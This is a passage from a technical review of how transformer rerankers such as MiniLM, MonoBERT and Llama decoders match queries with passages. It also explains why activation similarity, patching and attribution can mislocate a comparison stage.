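A correlation of 0.84 means that the regression accounts for about 71% of the variation in MiniLM's scores. In ranking, it preserves only about 63% of MiniLM's lead over random inputs. Because Lu and colleagues refitted the regressions on these datasets, the results show that the same ingredients remain informative, but not that one fixed formula works everywhere. They also don't report how well the regression does without the products of rarity and count, so it is hard to tell whether MiniLM multiplies the two as BM25 does.

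The account also omits the feed-forward layers, which hold a large share of a transformer's parameters. Lu and colleagues traced the signal through attention heads and left these layers for later work. They suggest that the unexplained part of the score may come from nonlinear steps, heads that other test passages would reveal, or general knowledge learned in pretraining.

Lu and colleagues' method of adding matching words also makes it hard to find heads that respond when a match is missing. Vast and colleagues found four MiniLM heads that attend across the texts more strongly when the passage is irrelevant (3.8, 9.9, 9.10 and 10.11), and none of them is in Lu and colleagues' circuit. If MiniLM uses these heads to detect signs of irrelevance, its score isn't just a sum of weighted matches.

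### Exact matches and matches by meaning

Vast and colleagues (2026) used several methods that give less detail than path patching but take less compute, so that they could compare MiniLM with MonoBERT-base and MonoBERT-large on familiar and unfamiliar data.

One method is attribution, which replaces part of the input with padding tokens and then moves in small steps from this neutral input back to the real one. It assigns each attention head and feed-forward neuron a share of the resulting change in the network's preference for a relevant passage over an irrelevant one. The most important 1% of components are spread over many layers, and attention heads are overrepresented among them. Of the ten most important heads in MiniLM, eight are matching heads in Lu and colleagues' circuit, whereas a random choice of ten would include about one. This overlap strongly supports the importance of those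 heads, since the two teams used different methods on the same network.

Another method is the information bottleneck. The input is divided into the same five parts as in the knockout experiments, so information can take 25 routes within and between them. Vast and colleagues gave each route in each head a value from 0 (closed) to 1 (open), then trained these values to close as many routes as possible without changing the predictions. With the trained values, MiniLM's nDCG@10 fell by at most 0.03 on any of ten collections. They had trouble closing many routes in MonoBERT-large while keeping its performance, so the results for that network are less clear.

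Attribution and the bottleneck give the same order for the main transfers, which happen first within and between the texts, then into the query's tokens, and finally into [CLS].

To learn what kind of match a head detects, Vast and colleagues measured how strongly it attends across the texts and whether this attention is concentrated on fewer tokens for relevant passages than for random ones. If more of the attention also went to identical tokens, they classified the head's matches as exact, and otherwise as semantic. The table lists the heads they name as the clearest examples.

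| Match | MiniLM (12 layers) | MonoBERT-base (12 layers) | MonoBERT-large (24 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 4.9, 7.9 | 3.0, 4.3 | 11.13, 15.13 |
| Semantic | 9.2 | 8.2, 9.9 | 15.9, 17.9 |

Semantic matches tend to come later than exact matches in all three networks, but the difference is small in MonoBERT-large, where layer 15 has clear examples of both and the exact-match heads aren't in early layers. "Semantic" here includes any match between different tokens, so a singular and its plural can count.

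Irrelevant passages can trigger exact-match heads if they share words with the query. When Vast and colleagues replaced the random passages with irrelevant ones that BM25 ranked highly, heads 11.13 and 15.13 in MonoBERT-large no longer stood out, but heads 4.9 and 7.9 in MiniLM still did.

Vast and colleagues (2025) examined how an attention head can detect matches. A head's attention score for two tokens with vectors x and y is, apart from scaling, xᵀAy, where the matrix A combines the head's query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K. A singular value decomposition splits A into pairs of directions, one for the attending token and one for the token it attends to. If the two directions in each pair are similar, tokens tend to score highly with tokens like themselves.

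For example, if A doubles a vector's first entry and leaves the second unchanged, the vector (1, 1) scores 3 with itself and 1 with (1, −1). If A instead rotates vectors by 90 degrees, the paired directions are perpendicular and every vector scores 0 with itself. In MonoBERT, the heads that responded most to relevant passages tended to have paired directions that agreed, and they also favoured attention between the two texts over attention within one text.

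Such a head compares whatever the tokens' vectors contain at its layer, which is mostly the words themselves in early layers and includes meaning from context in later ones. The same operation could therefore produce exact matches early and semantic matches later, without a separate comparison stage.

### The dispute over the order

Early on, researchers disagreed about whether rerankers encode the two texts before comparing them. In 2019, Qiao and colleagues described BERT as a model that matches the texts through their interaction and favors paraphrases. In 2020, Zhan and colleagues proposed that MonoBERT-large first encodes the texts separately, then lets them interact, and then bases its prediction on high-level representations. They also thought the passage's vectors depend little on the query.

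Lu and colleagues tried to reconcile the two views. In MiniLM's layers 0 to 8, the matching heads link passage tokens to query tokens, as Qiao and colleagues described. From about layer 8, the information gathers in the query's tokens, so the passage's vectors matter less, as Zhan and colleagues had argued. Both teams could therefore have observed real effects, but the first step of the proposed sequence still doesn't fit MiniLM, because matching begins in its first layer.

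Vast and colleagues found overlapping transfers in all three networks, which directly contradicts that first step. They argue that the early transfers between texts already serve to detect matches.

The evidence for this is strongest in the two 12-layer networks, where matching heads appear from layer 1. In MonoBERT-large, which Zhan and colleagues studied, most of them appear from layer 9 onwards. Information passes between the texts before layer 9, but that alone doesn't show that the network is comparing them. The first third of MonoBERT-large may therefore mainly encode the texts, though not in isolation from each other. Even in this network, encoding continues after matching starts, because the semantic matches rely on context that the network is still adding.

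### How [CLS] gathers the verdict

The three networks differ in how much work remains when the relevance information reaches [CLS].

MiniLM moves the important information into [CLS] within one to three layers, mostly from the query's tokens. MonoBERT-base and MonoBERT-large take longer, and MonoBERT-large draws on both the query and the passage. Vast and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jiang and colleagues, which found that MonoBERT-large's [CLS] starts to gather relevance information after layer 16.

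To find where the relevance judgment forms, Vast and colleagues used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups of vectors. They applied it at every layer to [CLS], to each of the first six query tokens and to the average of the passage's tokens. The groups were relevant passages, irrelevant passages that BM25 had retrieved, and random passages. In MiniLM, the groups become easier to separate with depth in all parts of the input. In the two MonoBERT networks, only [CLS] shows this pattern clearly, although the query's tokens also separate the groups better in the output of the late feed-forward layers, as do the passage's tokens in MonoBERT-base.

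Vast and colleagues conclude that MiniLM computes much of the relevance judgment in the query and passage tokens and passes a nearly finished result to [CLS], while MonoBERT-large passes less processed signals and refines them inside [CLS]. When they applied the final classifier to the separate updates in MonoBERT-large, the feed-forward output at [CLS] favoured "relevant" or "irrelevant" in layers 20 and 21, before the running vector did. This suggests that feed-forward layers help form the judgment in that network, so attention heads alone would not fully explain it. MonoBERT-base seems to do both, with an early judgment in [CLS] and further refinement in the other tokens.

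The results may overstate how clearly the networks normally separate relevant from irrelevant passages. Vast and colleagues included only passages that the network had classified correctly, which removes the cases where its vectors were most likely to be ambiguous. Separation was weaker, and came at later layers, when the irrelevant passages shared words with the query or when the data came from unfamiliar domains.

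Vast and colleagues offer two explanations for the differences between the networks. Before fine-tuning, BERT learned to predict from [CLS] whether one sentence follows another, so the MonoBERT networks may have inherited this use of [CLS] to judge pairs. MiniLM instead learned to imitate a larger network's attention. The second explanation is that computing the relevance score in a single token may take many layers, which would make this method more likely in the 24-layer network. Both explanations remain untested, because the comparison covers only three networks, which also differ in their fine-tuning.

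### Decoder-based rerankers

Many newer rerankers are decoders. Researchers usually put the document before the query, so matching can happen only at the query's tokens or later.

Liu, Mao and Wen (2025), in *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?*, looked for the components responsible for relevance judgments in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general chat model that they hadn't trained as a reranker. It has 32 layers of 32 heads each. They prompted it to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a document answers a query, or whether the first of two documents is more relevant than the second. For each of 100 MS MARCO queries, they used a relevant document and an irrelevant one that BM25 had retrieved.

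The researchers copied activations from a run whose correct answer was "yes" into a run whose correct answer was "no". They measured the effect as the share of the gap between the two runs' outputs that copying closed, so 1 means copying fully restored the "yes" output. At the documents' tokens, the effect was largest in the earliest layers, reaching 0.64 for the feed-forward part of layer 0 in the two-document task. In the middle layers, the effect was largest at the instruction's tokens. From layer 15, the effect fell towards zero at all these tokens and rose at the last token, where the model produces its answer.

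Liu and colleagues interpret this as three stages, in which the model extracts information from the texts, processes it according to the instruction and then produces the answer. But the large early effect doesn't show that the model encodes before it compares. The two runs differ only in the documents or their order, so copying a document token's activations from layer 0 mostly restores the original text. Any network that reads the document would show this effect, no matter when it makes the comparison.

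Three heads, 8.11, 10.1 and 10.2, are more relevant to matching because the query's tokens attend to the document in them. Copying only their attention scores had effects similar to copying their outputs, which suggests that their effect comes from where they attend. Even the strongest had an effect of only about 0.1. Liu and colleagues then replaced the outputs of selected heads with averages. The table gives the results when the model judged one document at a time. F1 measures the accuracy of its yes-or-no judgements, and a score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. BM25's original ranking has an nDCG@10 of 0.51.

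| Heads replaced | F1 | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| 80 random heads | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| 20 most influential at the document | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 20 most influential at the query | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| 20 most influential at the instruction | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| 20 most influential at the last token | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| All four groups | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Removing the heads at the query hurts the model, but it keeps most of its ability. Liu and colleagues suggest that other components hold the same information. Removing the heads at the last token does the most damage, but at least one of them, 31.1, mainly promotes the words "yes" and "no", so part of that damage may be to the model's ability to give the answer rather than to judge relevance.

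This decoder therefore seems to follow the same broad process as BERT-based rerankers. Query tokens take in information from the document in the middle layers, and the relevance judgment later reaches a single final position. Liu and colleagues found a similar progression in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They didn't test for soft counts or term rarity and didn't separate exact from semantic matches, so their results neither support nor contradict the BM25-like account.

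Some decoder-based rerankers use attention as the score. In the method that *HeadRank* (2026) builds on, the model processes all candidate documents followed by the query, and a document's score is the total attention it receives from the query's tokens. This total is much like the sum of Lu and colleagues' soft counts over the whole query. Only some heads give a useful signal, and the best ones can differ between queries, so *Learning to Route Queries to Heads for Attention-based Re-ranking* (2026) selects heads for each query. Such methods show that query-to-document attention contains information about relevance, but not that the model would use it to produce its own answer.

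There is less evidence on decoders fine-tuned for reranking. Vast and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chowdhury and colleagues, who tested which ranking features they could predict from such models' activations. They could predict the number and proportion of query words that a passage contains, which fits the idea that the models count matches. They found no linear representation of the BM25 score itself.

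## Why similar activations are not evidence of a comparison

Some researchers look for a comparison stage without examining attention. They record the vectors of two paired inputs at every layer and measure how similar the vectors are. An increase in similarity from some layer on does not show that the network starts comparing the inputs there, because activations can grow more similar for many reasons, most of which involve no comparison.

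In *How Does BERT Answer Questions?* (2019), van Aken, Winter and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to answer questions about a text, then reduced each layer's token vectors to two dimensions and plotted them. In one of the later phases of BERT's processing, the question's tokens lie close to those of the sentence that contains the answer, which the team describes as BERT matching the question with supporting facts. For the question "What is a common punishment in the UK and Ireland?", the supporting sentence also mentions common punishments, the UK and Ireland. Because they share so many words, BERT might give the two similar vectors even if it read each alone, and the team didn't test this.

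They had better evidence from classifiers that used a sentence's vectors to predict whether the sentence helps answer the question. The classifiers did best in the higher layers. The right prediction depends on the question, so the vectors in those layers probably contain some information from it, but the result only shows where in the network a classifier can make the prediction. *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA* (Ramnath, Nema and colleagues, 2020) used attribution instead of similarity on the same kind of task. Its conclusion was that BERT's initial layers focus on the interaction between question and passage and its later layers on understanding context, which is nearly the opposite order.

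### What the usual measures leave out

Cosine similarity compares two vectors directly and ignores their lengths. Two other common measures compare whole sets of vectors. Suppose a researcher runs n pairs of inputs and collects the vectors of the first inputs as the rows of a matrix X and those of their partners as the rows of Y. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced for comparing neural networks, first subtracts the average row from each matrix. In its usual linear form it is then

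CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is high if inputs that resemble each other in X have partners that resemble each other in Y. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, works in a similar way. It builds a table of the distances between all rows of X and another for Y, then correlates the two tables.

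Neither CKA nor RSA measures whether an input lies close to its own partner. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) explains that CKA stays the same if one set of activations is rotated, reflected or uniformly rescaled. The table compares four inputs, whose vectors are (3, 1), (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, −1), with two possible sets of partners.

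| Partners | Mean cosine within pairs | CKA | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), (3, −1), (3, 1), (3, −1) | 0.9 | 0 | −0.5 |
| The four inputs rotated by 90 degrees | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the first case, the cosine is high even though the inputs and their partners are unrelated except for an entry of 3 that they all share. The CKA and RSA scores are perfect in the second case, although every input is perpendicular to its partner.

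CKA also has an expected value above zero for unrelated activations. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that this chance level is roughly proportional to d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of pairs. For 1,000 pairs of unrelated vectors whose 768 entries all vary independently and equally, the expected CKA is about 768/(1,000 + 768), or 0.43. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which lowers this figure, but the number of directions can change from layer to layer and change CKA as a result. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) proves that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists and proposes a related distance that has one.

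CKA is also a poor guide to what a network does with its vectors. Davari and colleagues proved that moving a single point far enough can bring the CKA between two large, otherwise identical sets close to zero. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a 2023 survey, describes experiments that showed the opposite failure. Researchers removed components from a network's vectors, and CKA stayed high even after accuracy had fallen by more than 15 percent.

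### Convergence without contact

If an encoder processes two texts in separate runs, no layer can compare them, because no information passes between the runs. The texts' vectors can still converge. Suppose a text's vector has one entry for its topic and one for its wording, and each layer halves the wording entry. Two paraphrases start as (1, 2) and (1, −2). Two texts with similar wording but different topics start as (1, 2) and (−1, 2). The table shows the cosine similarity within each pair.

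| | Input | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same topic, different wording | −0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Different topic, similar wording | 0.60 | 0 | −0.60 | −0.88 |

This encoder only discards a detail that is irrelevant to its task, and it does so in the same way for every text. As a result, the activations for matching texts grow steadily more alike and those for the other texts grow apart, as one might also expect from a network that compares its inputs.

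Trained models can produce similar activations for two inputs even when they process each one separately. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) gave two decoders, LLaMA2-7B and BLOOM-560M, factual questions such as "What is the capital of Canada?" in several languages, one prompt at a time. They then measured the cosine similarity between the last-token vectors for the English version of a question and its translations. The similarity rose to around 0.8 in the middle layers and fell again in the last ones. They interpret this as a sign that the models handle facts in a space that is largely independent of language. If both versions had been in one prompt, the same rise could have been mistaken for the start of a comparison. *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in LaBSE, a multilingual encoder that processes each sentence separately,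 mean cosine similarity rises from 0.63 in the first layer to 0.76 in the middle layer.

Convergence doesn't even require training. Many networks use an operation called ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Nachum, Hazła and colleagues (2021), in *A Johnson–Lindenstrauss Framework for Randomly Initialized CNNs*, give the known rule for a wide, fully connected ReLU layer with random weights. If two inputs have a cosine of ρ, their outputs have a cosine of about

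[√(1 − ρ²) + (π − arccos ρ) × ρ] / π

The cosine between two perpendicular inputs therefore rises to 0.32 after one layer, then to 0.49, 0.60, 0.68 and 0.74 after the next four. The size of the effect depends on the network's design and the data. Nachum and colleagues found that a random convolutional layer barely changes the similarity of natural images, but *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured an average cosine of 0.99 between the outputs of an untrained ResNet, a common image network, for different images.

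### Other reasons for activations to grow alike

Activations often share a common direction, which researchers call anisotropy. Suppose each vector is the sum of a common part with a squared length of 9 and an independent part with a squared length of 1 that points in a random direction. For two unrelated inputs, the independent parts add nothing to the dot product on average, so the expected dot product is 9. Each vector has a squared length of about 10, so the expected cosine is about 0.9. If the squared length of the common part is 1 instead, the cosine is about 0.5. So if the squared length of the common part grows from 1 to 9 over several layers, the cosine between two unrelated inputs rises from about 0.5 to about 0.9.

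*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) found that randomly chosen words in GPT-2 have an average cosine similarity of roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, rising to almost 1 by layer 12. A few dimensions can be responsible for such high averages. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) reports layers in which one of 768 dimensions contributes more than 80% of the average cosine between random tokens. The cosine also depends on which of a model's vectors are compared. For ten unrelated sentences, *Lost in State Space* (2026) found a mean cosine of 0.9999 between the final internal states of Mamba, a language model that doesn't use attention, but only 0.45 between averages of the same model's token outputs.

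Researchers still disagree about the causes of anisotropy. A common explanation is that some words are much rarer than others, but Liang and colleagues also found anisotropy in untrained networks given random noise. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) argues that the syntax of language favours it and that training strengthens it.

Averaging over tokens makes the common part more dominant, because the independent parts partly cancel. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, derived that two unrelated texts of m and n tokens have an expected cosine of about

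1 / √[(1 + r/m) × (1 + r/n)]

where r is the squared length of the independent part divided by that of the common part. With r = 1, the cosine is 0.5 for single tokens and 0.91 for averages of ten. In four code models, the ratio of text lengths explained 52% to 75% of the variation in how much closer programs in other languages seemed to lie to their Python versions than to each other. Other researchers had interpreted this closeness as a sign that such models work through Python internally.

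A shared prompt template has a similar effect. Wang and colleagues' prompts all end with "The answer is:" or its translation. LLaMA2 usually treats the final colon as a separate token, so the last token is identical in most languages and the cosine similarity is high from the earliest layers. Chinese and Japanese use a different colon character and lack this early similarity. Tokens can also cluster because of their positions. In one of van Aken and colleagues' examples, tokens in layer 7 cluster by sentence, which the team attributes to the position vectors that BERT adds before its first layer.

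Activations also become similar when inputs share a label. *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (2023) describes earlier experiments in which classifiers separated different classes at a steady rate from layer to layer, so photographs of two different cats would become more alike even though the network processes each one separately. *Under the Shadow of Babel* (2025) reports that when a language model correctly solves a reasoning problem in two forms, such as English and Chinese, its vectors for the two become similar in the final layers. The paper infers that the model has formed functionally equivalent representations, but the two forms presumably also share an answer, which may explain the similarity.

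In a network that reads both inputs together, the shared label may be a result of the comparison. MiniLM, for example, comes to store relevance information in both query and passage tokens. If this makes the tokens more alike, the similarity appears many layers after the matching began.

Finally, attention can copy content from one input to the other. Suppose a query vector and a passage vector are perpendicular and have length one. If a head adds half of the query vector to the passage vector, their cosine rises from 0 to 0.45, whether or not the passage is relevant. There is little direct evidence of how much copying contributes to similarity. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports that a small Llama model in which tokens can attend in both directions has more similar word vectors in every layer than the one-directional original. This is consistent with more mixing making vectors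 more alike, but the two models also differ in training.

### Matches between vectors that stay far apart

A network can also compare two inputs without making their vectors more similar. Suppose the query token has the vector (1, 0), a matching passage token has (0, 1) and a non-matching one has (0, −1). In one layer, [CLS] copies the query token's vector. In the next, a head at [CLS] computes the passage token's attention score as 4 times the first entry of this copy times the second entry of the passage vector, which gives 4 for a match and −4 otherwise. If the only other token is a separator with a score of 0, softmax gives the passage token a weight of 0.98 for a match and 0.02 otherwise. [CLS] now holds the result of the comparison, but the query and passage vectors haven't changed, so their cosine is 0 in every layer.

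OpenAI's CLIP encodes images and captions separately and matches them well, but Liang and colleagues found that its image vectors and caption vectors occupy different regions of a sphere of radius one, with centres 0.82 apart. Adding the same amount to all the similarity scores leaves CLIP's contrastive loss unchanged, so a matching image and caption don't have to be close in absolute terms.

Two vectors can become more alike while their remaining difference has more effect on the model's predictions. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) ran sentences that use a word such as "bank" in different senses through three decoders, one sentence at a time. In Qwen2.5-32B, the median cosine distance between the word's two vectors was 0.38 in early layers, 0.63 in middle layers and 0.42 in late layers,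 but the next-token predictions differed most in the late layers. When the researchers copied the late vector from one sentence into the other, about 95% of the ten most likely next tokens matched those of the source sentence. This confirms that a modest difference in angle can determine the prediction, although a strong effect is unsurprising near the output, where little computation remains.

### Controls

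To help explain a rise in similarity, a researcher can run controls that process the inputs in separate passes, pair each input with the wrong partner, or subtract the average vector at each layer.

| Control | If the rise disappears | If the rise remains |
|---|---|---|
| Separate passes | It depended on information passing between the inputs, by copying or matching | Encoding each input alone is enough to produce it |
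| Mismatched partners | It depends on what the two inputs have in common | A shared direction, a template or indiscriminate copying is enough |
| Centring | A constant part of all vectors produced it | It involves content that varies between inputs, which separate encoding can also align |

Running a cross-encoder on one text alone changes token positions and gives the network an input unlike those in training. A closer control keeps both texts in place but blocks attention between them before the softmax, including the indirect routes through [CLS] and the separators. In a decoder, only the second text needs this control.

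Wang and colleagues measured the similarity of LLaMA2's activations for pairs of questions. When the two questions ask for different things, such as a capital and an official language, similarity drops at around layer 9. When both ask for a capital but of different countries, it starts to drop at layer 12. For translations of the same question, it stays high until layer 28. The early similarity therefore comes mostly from what all the prompts share, and the specific fact matters only later. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) also found that the gap in similarity between translated and unrelated sentences is largest in the middle layers, and *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) reports that similarity plateaus there for translations of the same question. These models processed each input separately, so a gap between matched and mismatched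 pairs isn't enough to establish that a model compared them.

The two controls are more informative together. Suppose matched pairs have a mean cosine of 0.75 in separate passes and mismatched pairs 0.60, and reading the inputs together raises both by 0.10, to 0.85 and 0.70. The equal increase suggests copying. An increase only in the matched pairs would suggest a response to the match. However, the cosine can distort this calculation. Adding half of a query vector to a passage vector raises a cosine of 0 by 0.45 but a cosine of 0.60 by only 0.21. Applying the mixed difference to the vectors themselves avoids this distortion.

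For CKA and similar measures, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the partners many times and compare the real score with the shuffled ones. If none of 199 shuffles reaches the real score, the probability of getting such a result by chance is at most 1 in 200. A researcher who picks the layer with the highest score must repeat that choice in every shuffle, because the highest of many chance values tends to be large. Earlier studies had reported that larger networks converge on the same representation of the world, even if some process images and others text. After calibration, this trend largely disappeared from measures of overall structure such as CKA, but the networks still matched in which inputs were each other's nearest neighbours.

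Two checks from *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) indicate how much centring is likely to matter. One is the average cosine of random pairs, and the other is the length of the average vector divided by the average length of the vectors, which is close to 1 if a common direction dominates. In the example with a common part of squared length 9, this ratio is 3/√10, or 0.95, and subtracting the average lowers the expected cosine from 0.9 to 0. The average must be taken over many inputs, because two vectors centred on their own average always point in opposite directions.

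None of these controls shows whether the network uses the similarity. A researcher can test this by blocking attention between the inputs in the layers where similarity rises, and then measuring both the similarity and the output. If the rise disappears but the output stays the same, the rise was a by-product, or later layers made up for the loss. If the output gets worse but the rise remains, the network relied on an exchange that the similarity measure did not capture. If both change, they depend on the same exchange, though the network may only have moved information between the inputs in those layers and compared it later. Swapping whole encodings between runs, a test described later, can narrow this down.

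Researchers have also changed the similarity directly. Davari and colleagues altered networks so that CKA became much higher or lower while the outputs stayed nearly the same. Liang and colleagues moved CLIP's image and caption vectors closer together or further apart, and CLIP did better on several classification tasks when they were further apart.

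## How methods for locating a computation err when matching is spread over layers

Besides similar activations, researchers cite results from activation patching, path patching, linear attribution and readouts from intermediate layers as evidence for a comparison stage. Each method assigns a number to every layer or component. When matching is spread over many layers, a peak or sudden drop in these numbers can look like the place where the network compares its inputs, but it often has another cause.

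### Four methods and the results that seem to mark a comparison

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain the method with two prompts. A researcher runs a language model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites one activation with the saved version. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries information about the landmark.

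For a reranker, suppose the macchiato query scores 6 with the coffee passage and −4 with the Sinbad passage. Copying one activation from the first run into the second raises the score from −4 to 1. The patch has then restored

[1 − (−4)] / [6 − (−4)] = 0.5

of the difference. Copying from the run with the right behaviour into the other is denoising, which tests whether an activation is enough to bring the behaviour back. Noising copies in the opposite direction and tests whether the behaviour depends on the activation. The usual candidates for a comparison stage are the layers where patching has the largest effect, or where the effect shifts from one token to another.

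Path patching, which Lu and colleagues used on MiniLM, limits a patch's effect to one chosen later component. In the original version, from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the researcher freezes the attention heads in between but recomputes the feed-forward layers, so a "direct" route between two heads can still pass through those layers. If a head that attends across the two inputs has a strong route to the final score, the researcher will then naturally treat that route as the candidate for the comparison.

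*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to test whole sets of routes, including on a matching task. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a language model predicts "athan". In the simplest account, a first-layer head records at "athan" that the previous token was "N". A second-layer head at the final "N" then finds the matching record and copies "athan". In a two-layer model, these routes explained 28% of what the second-layer heads contribute. Allowing further routes, mostly through other first-layer heads, raised this to 49%, so a simple circuit can miss part of how even two layers share a match.

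Linear attribution does not require intervening on the network. The residual stream is a running sum of the components' outputs, so a score that is a weighted sum of its final entries splits exactly into one share per component, as long as the final normalisation is held fixed. The components with the largest shares then appear to make the judgment.

A layerwise readout applies the network's own final classifier to vectors from earlier layers, as Vast and colleagues did with the [CLS] vector. With this method, the comparison appears to happen at the layer where the verdict first becomes readable, or where it reaches some fraction of its final size.

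### Patching curves fall when information moves on

Suppose a 12-layer decoder reads a passage, a query and a final token, where it produces a score. Layer 4 copies the passage's content to the final token, and no later layer reads the passage's tokens. A researcher takes two passages with different scores and patches the residual stream at the passage's tokens from one run into the other. Patching before layer 4 restores the whole difference in score, and patching after it restores none. Patching at the final token gives the reverse pattern.

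These curves are the same whether the decoder compares the passage with the query in layer 5, compares them in layer 11, or ignores the query and scores the passage by its style. The drop shows which layer is the last to read the passage's tokens, but it doesn't show what the decoder does with the information.

A large effect in a late layer does not show that the matching happens there either. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, an activation copied from layer N already reflects the work of every earlier layer in its original run. *Weight Patching* (2026) likewise states that activation patching also finds places that only route or collect a signal.

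Factual recall produces the same pattern, even though there is no second text to compare. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, added noise to the subject of a factual prompt and then restored clean activations at different places. In all four of their main models, restoring had a strong effect at the last subject token in the early to middle layers and at the answer position in the upper layers. So the similar shift between positions that Liu and colleagues found in Llama can't show when Llama compares anything.

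The layer this kind of tracing identifies can also depend on the prompt's wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), it placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16 for "is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and layer 20 for "remains the most iconic structure in". These are only a few examples, but such differences would be expected if the wording affects when information leaves the subject's tokens.

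### Changing one input also finds the components that carry it

Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head just copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of the two words. The table shows what patching the head or the neuron does when the second prompt replaces one or both words with random ones.

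| Words replaced | Head, noising | Head, denoising | Neuron, noising | Neuron, denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobel" | breaks | restores | breaks | restores |
| "Peace" | no effect | no effect | breaks | restores |
| both | breaks | no effect | breaks | restores |

The head responds only to "Nobel", while the neuron responds to both "Nobel" and "Peace". Replacing only "Nobel" therefore gives identical results for the two, and replacing only "Peace" misses the head. A researcher has to compare the results of several replacements to tell that the head carries information about one word while the neuron combines information about both.

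A model can respond to both inputs without comparing them. In the additive scorer from the opening example, replacing the coffee passage with the Sinbad passage raises the score by 2 for either query. Patching the passage's code would restore the whole difference, even though the scorer never relates the passage to the query. In the product scorer, the same replacement lowers the score by 10 for the macchiato query and raises it by 5 for the Sinbad query. Researchers can detect that the passage's effect depends on the query only by changing the query too.

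The patching studies of MiniLM and Llama never changed the query, so a component that only forwards document content could have shown up in either study. The stronger evidence for MiniLM's matching heads is their attention pattern, which patching doesn't measure.

### Encodings from a joint run already contain the partner

Researchers often call a passage's vectors at a given layer its encoding. In a network that reads both texts together, those vectors may already contain the result of comparing the two texts.

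The earlier networks A and B multiply two codes of 1 or −1, A in its first layer and B in its second. Suppose that after layer 1 the passage token holds the product in A but only the passage's code in B. A researcher copies the passage token's state after layer 1 from a run where both codes are 1 into a run where the query's code is 1 and the passage's is −1. The score changes from −1 to 1 in both networks. The researcher might conclude that layer 1 encodes the passage and that the comparison comes later. This is right for B, but in A the copied state already holds the result of the comparison.

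In MiniLM, for example, the query's tokens hold counts of their matches in the passage by the last few layers, so transplanting the query's vectors from one run into another would also transplant the counts. In a decoder, only the second text's vectors have this problem. When Liu and colleagues asked Llama which of two documents was more relevant, the second document's tokens could already contain information about the first.

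### Six layers that hide each other

Suppose each of a reranker's six layers finds one match between query and passage and adds 1 to a running total m. The score is min(m, 3), so matches beyond the third don't change it. The full network reaches m = 6 and scores 3. The layers share the matching equally, but the methods locate it in different places.

| Experiment | Result | Where the matching seems to be |
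|---|---|---|
| Remove one layer at a time | score stays at 3 every time | nowhere |
| Remove layers from 1 upwards | 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0 | layers 4 to 6 |
| Remove layers from 6 downwards | 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0 | layers 1 to 3 |
| Empty all layers, then restore one | score rises from 0 to 1 every time | all layers equally |
| Empty all layers, then restore any three | score returns to 3 | any three layers |
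| Read the score after each layer | 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 | layers 1 to 3 |

Removing one, two or three layers leaves m = 5, 4 or 3, so the score doesn't change. A researcher could run all 41 of these experiments and conclude that none of the layers matters. In an emptied run, restoring any of the 20 possible sets of three layers recovers the full score. A researcher who happened to restore layers 2, 3 and 5 first could report that those layers contain the entire comparison.

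Linear attribution gives each layer an equal share of m. The shares add up to m correctly, but they ignore the score's limit of 3. Attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching, multiplies the change in an activation by the slope of the output. At m = 6 the slope is zero, so every layer's estimate is zero. In the emptied run the slope is 1, so the six estimates add up to 6, although the score can't exceed 3. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) lists other known causes of error in this approximation, including effects that cancel out and softmax redistributing attention.

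A different final step would reverse the problem. If the score were 3 only when all six layers had found their match, and 0 otherwise, removing any one layer would reduce the score to 0, and restoring any one layer alone would leave it at 0. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the two cases as OR gates and AND gates. Denoising, which restores activations, finds all the inputs to an OR gate, while noising, which disrupts them, finds all those to an AND gate, so the two kinds of patching are not interchangeable.

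Real rerankers have some of the same properties. MiniLM's matching heads are spread over layers 0 to 8, and its softmax flattens the effect of repeated words. Lu and colleagues tested whether the heads were necessary by replacing all 13 together, which avoided the problem of one head hiding another's effect.

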